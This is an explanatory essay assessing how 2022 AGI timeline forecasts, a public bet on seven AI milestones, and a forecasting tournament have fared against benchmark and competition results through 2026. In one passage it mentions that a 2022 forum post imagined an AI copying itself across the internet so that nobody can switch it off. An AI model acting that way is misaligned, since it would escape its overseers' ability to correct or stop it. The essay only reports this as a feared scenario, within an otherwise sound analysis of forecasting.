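# Were the 2022 AGI timeline updates right? The record from 2023 to 2026

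## What forecasters changed in 2022 and how to judge it now

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or influence. It is usually a probability distribution over years, though people tend to quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. During 2022, as very large neural networks produced strong results, many forecasters moved their medians earlier, some by about ten years. As of late 2026, those changes can be judged against a four-year record, and much of the difficulty is deciding which parts of that record are relevant.

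Most timelines forecast either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI (TAI). AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. TAI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. The two could arrive at different times, because AGI is defined by what it can do and TAI by its effects. Regulations might keep a machine that could do any office job out of use for years, while a machine that was good only at research might transform the economy.

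In practice, everyone defines AGI a little differently. Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities on future events and build up a score, has a question on "weakly general AI". An April 2022 blog post, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who describes this as a single system that can pass a form of Turing test (conversing well enough to pass for a person), score well on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and play video games. This standard is much lower than being able to do most cognitive work.

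Metaculus also has a more demanding question on general AI. According to an April 2022 reply to the forum question *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, its forecasters' median was then 2045, with a lower quartile of 2032 and an upper quartile of 2067. They therefore saw a one-in-four chance of arrival within ten years and another one-in-four chance of a wait of 45 years or more, which the median alone doesn't show. The reply also included a warning that a system could meet the question's criteria and still not replace people at every task.

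### The results behind the updates

Four results from the spring and early summer of 2022, all from Google or its sister laboratory DeepMind, did much to prompt the updates. In March, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that developers of language models had been using computing power inefficiently. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network) and the amount of training text should increase in proportion to each other. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, was trained with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests.

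Google's PaLM followed in April, with 540 billion parameters. According to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), it had the best results of its day on few-shot tests, in which a model gets a handful of worked examples in its prompt and no further training. In May, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network with only 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. At the end of June, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical and scientific text. Minerva solved 50.3% of the problems in a test where the best published score had been 6.9%.

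None of these results translates directly into a date. Chinchilla, for example, could move a forecast either way. Under the older rule of thumb, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Under the new one, both grow by a factor of about 3.2. Forecasters who focused on what a given budget could buy had reason to move their dates earlier, since the same money now bought a better model. But if they believed AGI needs a network roughly the size of the human brain, however well it is trained, they now had to assume that training it would take much more text and computation, which pushes the date later.

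Gato learned by imitating recordings of programs that each specialised in one task, and those programs still beat it on the Atari games. On a scale where random play scores zero and the specialist scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. That is modest skill, but its breadth mattered to anyone forecasting "weakly general AI", because that question requires one system that handles both language and games. Until Gato, it was reasonable to doubt that any laboratory would bother to build one.

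The best-known forecaster to update was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report had shaped much of the timelines debate. She moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported that the Metaculus crowd's forecast for weakly general AI had gone from about 20 years away to about 10. He wasn't sure the news justified the change, since he could recall "four or five things this exciting in the past decade". If each had justified a ten-year cut, together they would have taken 40 or 50 years off the forecast. A commenter under the post *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* also noted that the crowd's date seems to start falling around December 2021, before any of the four results came out. The shift was therefore probably only partly a response to those results.

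### What MMLU and MATH measure

People arguing about the 2022 updates often cite two benchmarks (standard sets of questions with fixed scoring rules). Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, was the first author of both.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. The paper estimates expert level at about 89.8%, based on the scores of top exam-takers where available and educated guesses elsewhere. GPT-3, the largest model tested in the paper, got 43.9%, with almost 70% in its best subject and close to chance in several others. Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022.

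MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) scores a model only on whether its final answer matches the reference. For comparison, six university students attempted 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Such a small sample is weak evidence for claims about "human level", but it does show how hard the problems are. The language models of 2021 got between 3.0% and 6.9%.

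The MATH paper also made a conditional prediction. If accuracy kept rising with model size at the observed rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which is too many to build. The paper concluded that progress would take new algorithms. About fifteen months later, Minerva passed 40% with about 5 × 10¹¹ parameters.

Scaling alone doesn't explain Minerva's gain on MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 4.4% and the 540-billion one 8.8%, so a nearly ninefold increase in size added about four points. Further training on technical text raised the larger model's score to 33.6%. The rest of the gain came from having the model attempt each problem 64 times and submit its most common answer. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that size alone wouldn't solve their benchmark, but it was wrong to infer that the benchmark would remain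 unsolved for long, because the missing methods were fairly ordinary. Minerva also writes out its working before each answer, which had lowered accuracy when Hendrycks and colleagues tried it in 2021.

Forecasters had not expected this progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of both benchmarks, had paid for forecasts of the best MATH score as of June 2022, and the forecasters predicted 12.7%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) admits that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

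### Why nobody can mark a 2040 forecast yet

Benchmark forecasts are useful because they can be checked on a set date. In July 2022, Steinhardt published probability distributions for the scores of June 2023. The best MATH result by then was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Both are close enough to the median to be unsurprising, whereas a result at the 99th percentile would have suggested a problem with his forecast. With enough forecasts, a reader can check whether the results are spread evenly across a forecaster's percentiles, as they should be if the stated probabilities are well calibrated.

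A median forecast of 2040 means that the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of that year as to arrive later or never. The same forecaster also puts a small probability on 2026 and a large one on the years after 2050. AGI will arrive at most once, and a single arrival in 2028 or 2055 wouldn't contradict the forecast, though either would make other forecasts look better by comparison. Forecasters with medians of 2040 and 2060 both expected that there would be no AGI in 2026.

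A reader can judge each update by three separate tests. The direction test is whether the forecaster was right to move the predicted date earlier. The size test is whether they moved it far enough. The date test is whether the predicted date has passed and, if so, whether the predicted event happened.

A forecaster can be right about the direction of an update and wrong about its size. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI arrives in 2035. A forecaster who in 2022 moved their median from 2060 to 2025 moved it in the right direction but ten years too far, and 2025 passed without AGI. Another who moved from 2060 to 2050 also went in the right direction but stopped fifteen years short.

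The size of the updates is the hardest of these to judge before AGI arrives. A better check than current opinion is to work out what a 2022 forecast implied about the years since, then see whether measured progress was faster or slower. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, describes a timeline centred on the 2050s as no longer plausible and puts the range of present views at the late 2020s to the 2040s. By that standard, she was right to update in 2022 and perhaps should have moved a little further. But if the 2026 forecasts are too early, they will make the 2022 updates look too small even if they weren't.

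### How much the calendar can tell

The passing of time gives us some information about the forecasts, and a small calculation with made-up figures shows how much. Suppose three forecasters agree on a definition of AGI, and each states the probability that it will arrive by the end of 2026. If it doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood of that outcome under each forecast is one minus the stated probability.

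| Stated chance of arrival by end of 2026 | Likelihood of non-arrival | Ratio in favour of the 3% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 1 |
| 7% | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.6 |

Under Bayes' rule, a reader updates the odds between any two forecasters by multiplying them by the ratio of their likelihoods. For the people who said 3% and 7%, the ratio is 0.97/0.93, or about 1.04, which is almost no evidence, even though one of them thought arrival more than twice as likely as the other did. Comparing either of them with the person who said 40% gives a ratio of about 1.6, which is real but mild evidence against the 40% forecast. A reader who began with a third of their trust in each forecaster would end at roughly 39%, 37% and 24%.

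Non-arrival is evidence against the 40% forecast but does not refute it. Even against a forecast with its median exactly at the end of 2026, non-arrival would favour the 3% forecast by only about two to one. For that ratio to reach ten to one, the bolder forecast would have to have given arrival a chance of about 90%. Arrival would have favoured the 40% forecast over the 3% forecast by more than thirteen to one.

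Most people who updated in 2022 put the chance of AGI by 2026 well below 40%. Cotra's new median, for example, was 2040, and too little time has passed to test it much. So far, we can use the passage of time to judge the shortest forecasts, but we need other evidence for the rest.

### Judging by proxies

That leaves proxies, which are measurable milestones like exam scores that people use as evidence about a target they can't measure directly. The public bet made in April 2022 against short timelines uses such milestones. As with the three forecasters, a proxy result favours one timeline over another only to the extent that the two led people to expect different results. When everyone underestimates progress, as Steinhardt's paid forecasters and the experts he talked to did on MATH in 2022, the result doesn't show whose timeline is better, but it gives all of them a reason to expect faster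 progress.

The main weakness of proxies is that passing one may show less about general ability than people assumed when they chose it. The 2020 MMLU paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues, opens with an example. Researchers introduced a language test called GLUE in 2018, and the top models beat the human score within a year. A harder version, SuperGLUE, followed, and models nearly matched people on it about a year later. Yet the models remained well below people at understanding language as a whole. The paper proposes MMLU as "an enduring and informative goalpost", on the grounds that a model would need wide knowledge and expert-level problem solving to do well on it. That may be right, but the designers of earlier tests presumably had similar hopes.

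The problem is more concrete in MATH, which counts a solution as correct if the final answer matches, however poor the reasoning. Tools also change what the score means. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%, and a reader asked under Steinhardt's post why this shouldn't count. The reply was that many of the competition problems are far easier with a computer, because a short script can try a thousand candidate answers and keep the one that works. A high score would then be evidence of skill at writing short scripts.

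Some proxies are still stronger evidence than others, depending on how the model got its score. According to Steinhardt, the record MMLU result of mid-2023 came from GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt and no special training for the test, while the MATH record came from a project that had tuned GPT-4 on mathematical text. A gain that comes from general improvement is better evidence about AGI than one that developers specifically targeted. Even so, it is an exam result, and many people who do well in exams struggle in the job.

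## The April 2022 bet against short timelines

In early April 2022, days after Google announced PaLM, a member of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, posted an appeal now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The author estimated a more than 30% chance that AI systems would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in only three to seven years. The proposed fire alarm was a campaign among AI researchers for limits on the use of computing power.

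The evidence came from a single week. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) reproduces the links, which lead to PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and two Twitter threads by robotics researchers at Google. In the comments under the fire-alarm post, its author wrote that these results supplied a large part of what was needed to build a real-world version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The author thought combining the pieces would almost certainly not work right away, but gave it a more than 30% chance of working with five years of parallel research.

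The claim changed during the debate. One commenter quoted an earlier version, in which it was "quite likely" that AI was in a fast takeoff (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability) and two to five years from AGI. Another complained that the author had named no events that could prove the forecast wrong, and so could claim to have been "basically correct" whatever happened.

On 10 April the author called the post "rash and ill-conceived" and withdrew the call for an alarm. The author still stood by the probability of roughly human-level AGI, but conceded that such an AGI might not be able to improve itself quickly. Rapid self-improvement had been the main reason for alarm.

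### The terms

The day before the retraction, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) called the claim "strongly overstated" in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven conditions and would lose if more than one came true. The offer had two versions, one at 1:1 odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026 and one at 3:1 odds in their favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

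| Condition | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Above 80% on every one of the 57 subjects | Average above 80% since GPT-4 (March 2023); every subject unproven |
| Training run | More than 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of hardware time at cloud prices, for one model | Spending unsettled; 10³⁰ operations far off |
| MATH | Above 90% with no calculator or code | Met in May 2024 by a mathematical version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro |
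| APPS (programming problems) | Above 80% of competition-level problems solved at the first attempt | Unproven |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Gold medal on questions absent from the training data | Met in July 2025 by models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Dishes | A robot reliably washes and puts away dishes in under 120% of the human time | Still unmet in 2025 |
| Tesla | Fewer than one major self-driving mistake per 100,000 miles | Still unmet in 2025 |

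Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. At those odds, Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% confident that at least two conditions would be met by 2030 to expect a profit.

Several commenters pointed out that the bet was a strange test for someone who believed the original post. A person who gives dangerous AI within seven years a 30% chance has no obvious reason to give the bet's conditions a 75% chance. Barnett replied that the conditions fell well short of AGI, so a believer should think them much more likely than AGI. Others noted that money is worth little after a catastrophe, and that a 33% return over eight years is worse than an index fund's. The small number of takers is therefore weak evidence about how many people believed in short timelines.

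### Grading the seven conditions

By the dates in the table, Barnett and Besiroglu lost in July 2025, when the IMO result satisfied a second condition. The same two results also settle the 2030 version of the bet. The other five conditions can't change who won, but they affect how to interpret the loss.

In May 2024, Google reported 91.1% on MATH without tools, by sampling 256 solutions to each problem and using a second model to choose among them. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% that September on a 500-problem subset, with one attempt per problem. The bet excluded results from models that had seen test questions in training, and a commenter under Barnett and Besiroglu's post pointed to 2024 research suggesting such contamination. Models did worse on MATH problems when researchers changed the numbers. Another commenter replied that the original numbers are chosen to work out neatly, so the altered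 problems may be harder for people too. GPT and Claude models had shown little sign of memorisation on a new set of grade-school problems. Contamination may have raised the MATH scores somewhat, but it is not a strong reason to reject them.

The criteria for the IMO condition came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had made a public forecast on the same question. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by the end of 2025 at less than 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, put it at more than 16%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. (Manifold is a website where people trade on forecasts with play money.) Someone who relied on either forecast in 2022 had good reason to treat this condition as unlikely.

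The MMLU condition may never have been met as written, although it looks like the easiest of the seven. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in March 2023, and people soon told Barnett that he had lost this condition. He answered that the terms required more than 80% in every subject. That is harder to achieve because the answer key is unreliable. A later check found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. Some are only ambiguities, but a model that always gave the true answer would probably still score below 80% in virology, and one that passed might have memorised the key.

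Public subject-by-subject results have been available since Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which gives every model the same five worked examples and requires it to write out the letter of its answer. Some earlier leaderboards instead compared the probabilities a model assigned to the letters. This difference in method can move a score by a few points, enough to change whether a model meets some of the 57 separate thresholds, but it doesn't cast doubt on the general level of ability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) lists a top score of 92.38%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores no longer distinguish them.

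APPS has a similar problem, because developers moved on to other coding benchmarks and none is known to have published a first-attempt score above 80% on its competition-level problems. Models that can win gold at the IMO could quite possibly reach that score, but the bet required a public document. The APPS test cases were also weaker than Barnett had realised. DeepMind's paper on its programming system AlphaCode showed that incorrect code could pass them.

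The training condition combines two thresholds of very different sizes. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A billion dollars then buys 500 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 10³⁰ operations would cost about $1.4 trillion. The billion-dollar threshold is much more plausible, since renting 200,000 such chips for about 104 days would cost that much. But the money must be spent on a single run, so a $2 billion computer that trains ten models would not necessarily qualify. Developers rarely publish the cost of individual runs, so deciding whether a run qualifies would depend on outside estimates.

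The two physical conditions have stricter rules of evidence. A video of a robot unloading a dishwasher doesn't count unless it comes with failure rates and timings, and errors that could break a dish must occur in fewer than 1% of full tests. When a commenter suggested that Boston Dynamics had slowly completed the task in 2016, Barnett replied that the video showed a robot putting one cup into a dishwasher and one can into a bin, and that the movements looked pre-programmed.

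The driving condition requires Tesla itself to report an error rate that includes the mistakes a human driver prevented. The safety figures Tesla publishes count only crashes. Another company's driverless taxis wouldn't qualify however well they drove, although a commenter had asked for the terms to include Waymo and Aurora. The condition could therefore stay unmet long after some cars drive themselves safely, so its remaining unmet is little evidence about self-driving in general.

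### What changed Barnett's mind

Barnett's confidence fell in stages. Minerva's MATH result in the summer of 2022 led him to download the dataset and read the problems. He found that many required only routine use of a formula, and later estimated the share at about 80%. He also learned that the earlier record of 6.9% belonged to a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model than the best of 2021. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At 25%, the 2030 bet had an expected value of zero for him, because a 25% chance of gaining $1,500 balances a 75% chance of losing $500.

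Barnett moved his AGI median by only a few years, because he thought MATH had turned out to be easy, not that language models had turned out to be good at mathematics. A commenter objected that this was a reason to expect AGI sooner. If a little extra training and better prompting could produce such a gain, the existing models had been more capable than anyone realised. The objection seems right to the extent that Barnett had been judging those models by their poor scores.

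OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which improved on GPT-3. OpenAI mainly added a further stage of training, in which people wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI trained the model to produce the kind of answer they ranked highly. Users could now ask an ordinary question and get a coherent reply, where before they had often needed to phrase a prompt skilfully.

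Five days later, Barnett published *Updating my AI timelines* (2022). His median for TAI was now 2047, and he thought the most likely year was around 2035. He had previously expected radical change around 2070, more than twenty years after his new median. He defined TAI as arriving in the first year when the world economy grows by more than 30%, or with an event of similar importance.

His first reason concerned multi-step reasoning. He had expected language models to struggle with it, because one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Using the models, including ChatGPT, persuaded him that it was about as hard for them as summarising a document. He put the change down to his earlier ignorance of what the models could do, not to any major new ability he had seen in GPT-3.5. In the comments he said that his earlier attempts to get dialogue out of GPT-3 had often been incoherent, and that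 ChatGPT had changed his mind more than almost any other language model.

Even then, it was hard to tell whether ChatGPT was also more capable. One user had asked an older GPT-3.5 model whether a fast thief would have escaped a slow policeman if the policeman hadn't slipped on spilled oil during the chase. The model wrongly answered that the policeman would have caught him, and the user reported that ChatGPT handled such questions well. A second user later ran the question on several of OpenAI's models, including a close relative of the one behind ChatGPT, and they all got it wrong. Neither report is strong evidence, because there were so few trials.

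Barnett's other reasons had little to do with ChatGPT. He had built a mathematical model of TAI timelines with a median of 2037. He had given too little weight to the possibility that AI would speed up its own development and that companies would spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He cut his estimate of delays from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. He had also noticed that almost everyone else was moving their dates earlier, and he tried to allow for a bandwagon effect. The shift is weaker evidence than it looks if they were all reacting to the same few systems.

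OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It could take images as well as text, though OpenAI held back the image feature at first and didn't disclose the model's size or how it was trained. On MMLU it scored 86.4%, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that it placed around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had placed around the bottom 10%, though the comparison group included many people resitting after failing. It remained below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. OpenAI already had GPT-4 in August 2022, so when Barnett revised his timelines that December, the public hadn't yet seen the best model in existence.

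Barnett conceded on 16 March. He thought he would very probably lose, and that any win would be on a technicality. He had also said he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023 and added no explanation to the post. Both men paid. One of the winners accepted the early settlement but reserved the right to reverse it "should the world turn out unexpectedly in our favor".

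They conceded because of where the trends were heading, though neither man had yet lost under the written terms. At the end of 2023, GPT-4's record on MATH still relied on running code, which the bet excluded, and the IMO gold was a year and a half away. In early 2025, a copy of Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still showed them with an 8% chance of winning. Barnett commented there that he expected to lose because his timelines had been too long and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, which simple extrapolation would have shown to be within reach. He thought he could win only if something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the chosen benchmarks, which is roughly what happened with at least one of them, APPS.

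In a retrospective written just before he conceded, Barnett criticized almost every condition and defended only the one about a dishwashing robot. He wrote that he wasn't sure what he had been thinking with the Tesla condition, because self-driving technology was already quite good and 100,000 miles isn't very far. That condition was still unmet in 2025. The trends he had neglected predicted exam scores well but self-driving poorly, so he was probably too hard on himself about Tesla.

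### From the lost bet to the three-to-seven-year claim

In 2025 a commenter on the fire-alarm post argued that it had turned out to be right and its critics wrong, citing the bets the critics had lost. Someone in the same exchange noted that all the benchmark and mathematical conditions had been met, but the two "real world" conditions had not.

A reader had put a stronger version of the argument to Barnett in March 2023. The reader argued that if slow progress would have disproved the short-timelines hypothesis, then fast progress should lead a rational person to believe it and to expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. But failing to disprove a hypothesis doesn't by itself confirm it. As with any proxy, fast progress supports short timelines only to the extent that it was more likely under short timelines than under longer ones.

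Suppose, for illustration, that two or more conditions had a 90% chance of coming true by 2026 if the fire-alarm post was right, and a 50% chance if it was wrong. Seeing them come true then multiplies the odds that the post was right by 1.8. A reader who began at 10% would move to about 17%, and one who began at 30% would move to about 44%. Now suppose a careful forecaster with long timelines would have given 80% instead of 50%, because the benchmark trends pointed that way. The multiplier falls to about 1.1, which would barely change the reader's view. Barnett's retrospective supports something like the second case, since he thought anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that his predictions were poor.

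Barnett replied that people mean different things by AGI. If it meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The second date was later because regulation, war and other setbacks could cause delay. He had already made the same distinction in April 2022, when he wrote of a "huge gap" between good benchmark results and a transformed economy and gave himself a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet.

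Another of his statements is harder to defend. In the same discussion, he said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI were imminent while AI still couldn't drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematical word problems. AI has since overcome one of these three obstacles, sooner than he expected. He and Besiroglu had also presented the bet as a way to make their disagreement with the post concrete.

A forecaster can expect both long timelines and rapid progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes this point about a later set of predictions, but it also found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. Since short timelines and expectations of rapid benchmark progress often go together, a surprise about one is some evidence about the other.

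How much the robot and the car matter depends on the kind of danger one has in mind. For Barnett, who cared about AI that could automate a wide range of work, failure at physical tasks is good evidence that the transformation is some way off. The fire-alarm post's author had never expected those conditions to matter. In the discussion of the bet, the author imagined a system with extreme skill at software engineering but a grasp of the physical world not much better than that of 2022 systems, and named MMLU and APPS as the two conditions likely to be met. Such a system could be dangerous without being able to do physical tasks. The unmet physical conditions therefore don't count for much against the post, and the mathematical results, which the author was less sure about, are only indirect evidence for it.

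Getting the direction right was also much easier than getting the dates right. One commenter in April 2022 expected all seven conditions to be met by 2024, and so was on the winning side of the bet but badly misjudged the pace. Another, who worked with robots, predicted that the MMLU, MATH, APPS and IMO conditions would not be met even by 2030.

The post's window runs from April 2025 to April 2029, and only about eighteen months of it had passed by October 2026. None of the seven conditions measures danger, and the author never said what would count as "extremely dangerous". The post describes an AI that copies itself across the internet and that nobody can switch off, but the phrase alone might cover a system that gives criminals a powerful hacking tool. Even with an agreed definition, if no such system arrived by the end of the window, the result would favour a sceptic who had given it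 a 10% chance by only about 1.3 to one, whereas an arrival would favour the post by three to one.

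## Forecasters and researchers who expected slower progress in 2022

Barnett and Besiroglu had plenty of company. While their bet was open, a team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and the rest were specialists. (One group had 80 members and the other 89, but published accounts disagree about which was which.)

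The organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. Their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions about the next three, ten, and thirty or more years. Participants first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then discussed the questions with others of their own type and could revise their answers, typically spending dozens of hours on the work. The organisers also brought the two types together to argue.

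The organisers couldn't score forecasts for 2100 in time to pay the forecasters, so they paid for things they could measure sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately guessed what other participants would forecast. Guessing other people's forecasts is a risky substitute for accuracy, because if everyone underestimates AI progress, the bonus goes to whoever best predicts that underestimate.

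*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Participants suggested some reasons in comments under the institute's announcement. One often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then, and another doubted that written comment threads were an adequate way to persuade people.

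The specialists were also an unusual sample. According to other comments there, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9%. The specialists were probably more likely than a typical academic to have heard the case for short timelines.

### Scoring the AI forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the 38 were about AI benchmarks. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. QuALITY, one of the tests in the table, measures reading comprehension on long passages.

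| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold medal in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The superforecasters and AI experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Their first forecasts for MATH were especially poor. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that they saw only a 5% chance of the best score in 2024 exceeding 55%, and Minerva scored close to 55% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt acknowledges that some of them may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and one participant cited his earlier results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The AI experts' final median forecast for 2024 was 80%. The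 actual figure was 94.8%, as recorded in *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, a Metaculus question that Barnett (2021) wrote before the bet.

Some of the forecasts were too low even for the technology available at the time. On Hypermind, the site that hosted Steinhardt's paid forecasts, the median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt had calculated that a developer could reach 74.2% just by combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla. Secrecy also contributed. One person who took part in both Hypermind and the tournament knew GPT-4's MMLU result months before it was public, and so skipped the MMLU question.

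The IMO result is the most striking, and it favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to one. Based on this question alone, readers who had trusted the two groups equally would now place about 79% of their trust in the experts. This is stronger evidence than the passage of time alone has given about most timelines.

A single question provides only limited evidence. A forecaster who correctly gives 2.3% to each of 38 events should expect about one of them to happen, so one such surprise is unremarkable. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence because the questions aren't independent: faster progress in language models would raise all four results. The true ratio is between 3.7 and 65, and probably much closer to 3.7.

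The ratio also compares the two groups only with each other. Someone who had given the IMO gold a 30% chance would have beaten the experts by about the same ratio as the experts beat the superforecasters.

Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute notes that such rules are hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

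Climate technology explains part of the parity. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the two medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the actual figure was 0.01. Here, too, the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters, but this time it made their forecasts less accurate. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about the pace of their own field. If so, the AI experts' lead on the benchmarks is weaker evidence of insight into AI than it seems.

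The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whose timelines to prefer. A better test comes in 2030, when we will know whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one; otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

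### How reasoning models work

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If it has to answer at once, it can't do much more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one. Writing out the working lets it do more, which is part of why Minerva did well. But Minerva learned to write out its working by imitating human text, and textbooks usually leave out the false starts.

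A reasoning model is trained further by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts each problem many times, and the training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. A program checks only the final answers, so nobody has to write out the solutions. Over many problems, the model learns to write much longer reasoning, in which it checks its own steps and drops approaches that aren't working. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. It did not publish its full training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one in January 2025.

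Besides using larger training runs, developers could now improve results by letting the finished model work longer on each problem, or by running many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. A forecast based only on the size of future models would miss these gains.

Steinhardt's own forecast shows how easily forecasters can overlook sources of progress. In July 2022 he listed improvements that might raise the MATH score over the following year and guessed how many points each would add. Most of them happened, although he had expected only some to. He also forgot that larger models would train on more text. His total was about right, but he concluded that forecasters should leave room for "other" improvements they can't name. Reasoning models were one such improvement for anyone forecasting several years ahead in 2022.

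Reasoning models don't explain all the tournament's misses, though, because GPT-4's MMLU score and Google's MATH score both came before o1. The superforecasters missed those results because they underestimated fairly ordinary progress from larger models, more training text and repeated attempts at each problem.

The IMO gold fits the explanation better. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the answer, and olympiad problems suit models that can work through long arguments. They are still harder to train for than MATH, because they require proofs and may have no final number to check. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* described xAI's reasoning model as the best available at "grinding out" solutions to medium-hard competition problems, but with much room for improvement in its proofs. Forecasters had chosen many of their AI questions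 from mathematics because the answers are easy to score, which also made performance on those questions unusually likely to improve with the new training method.

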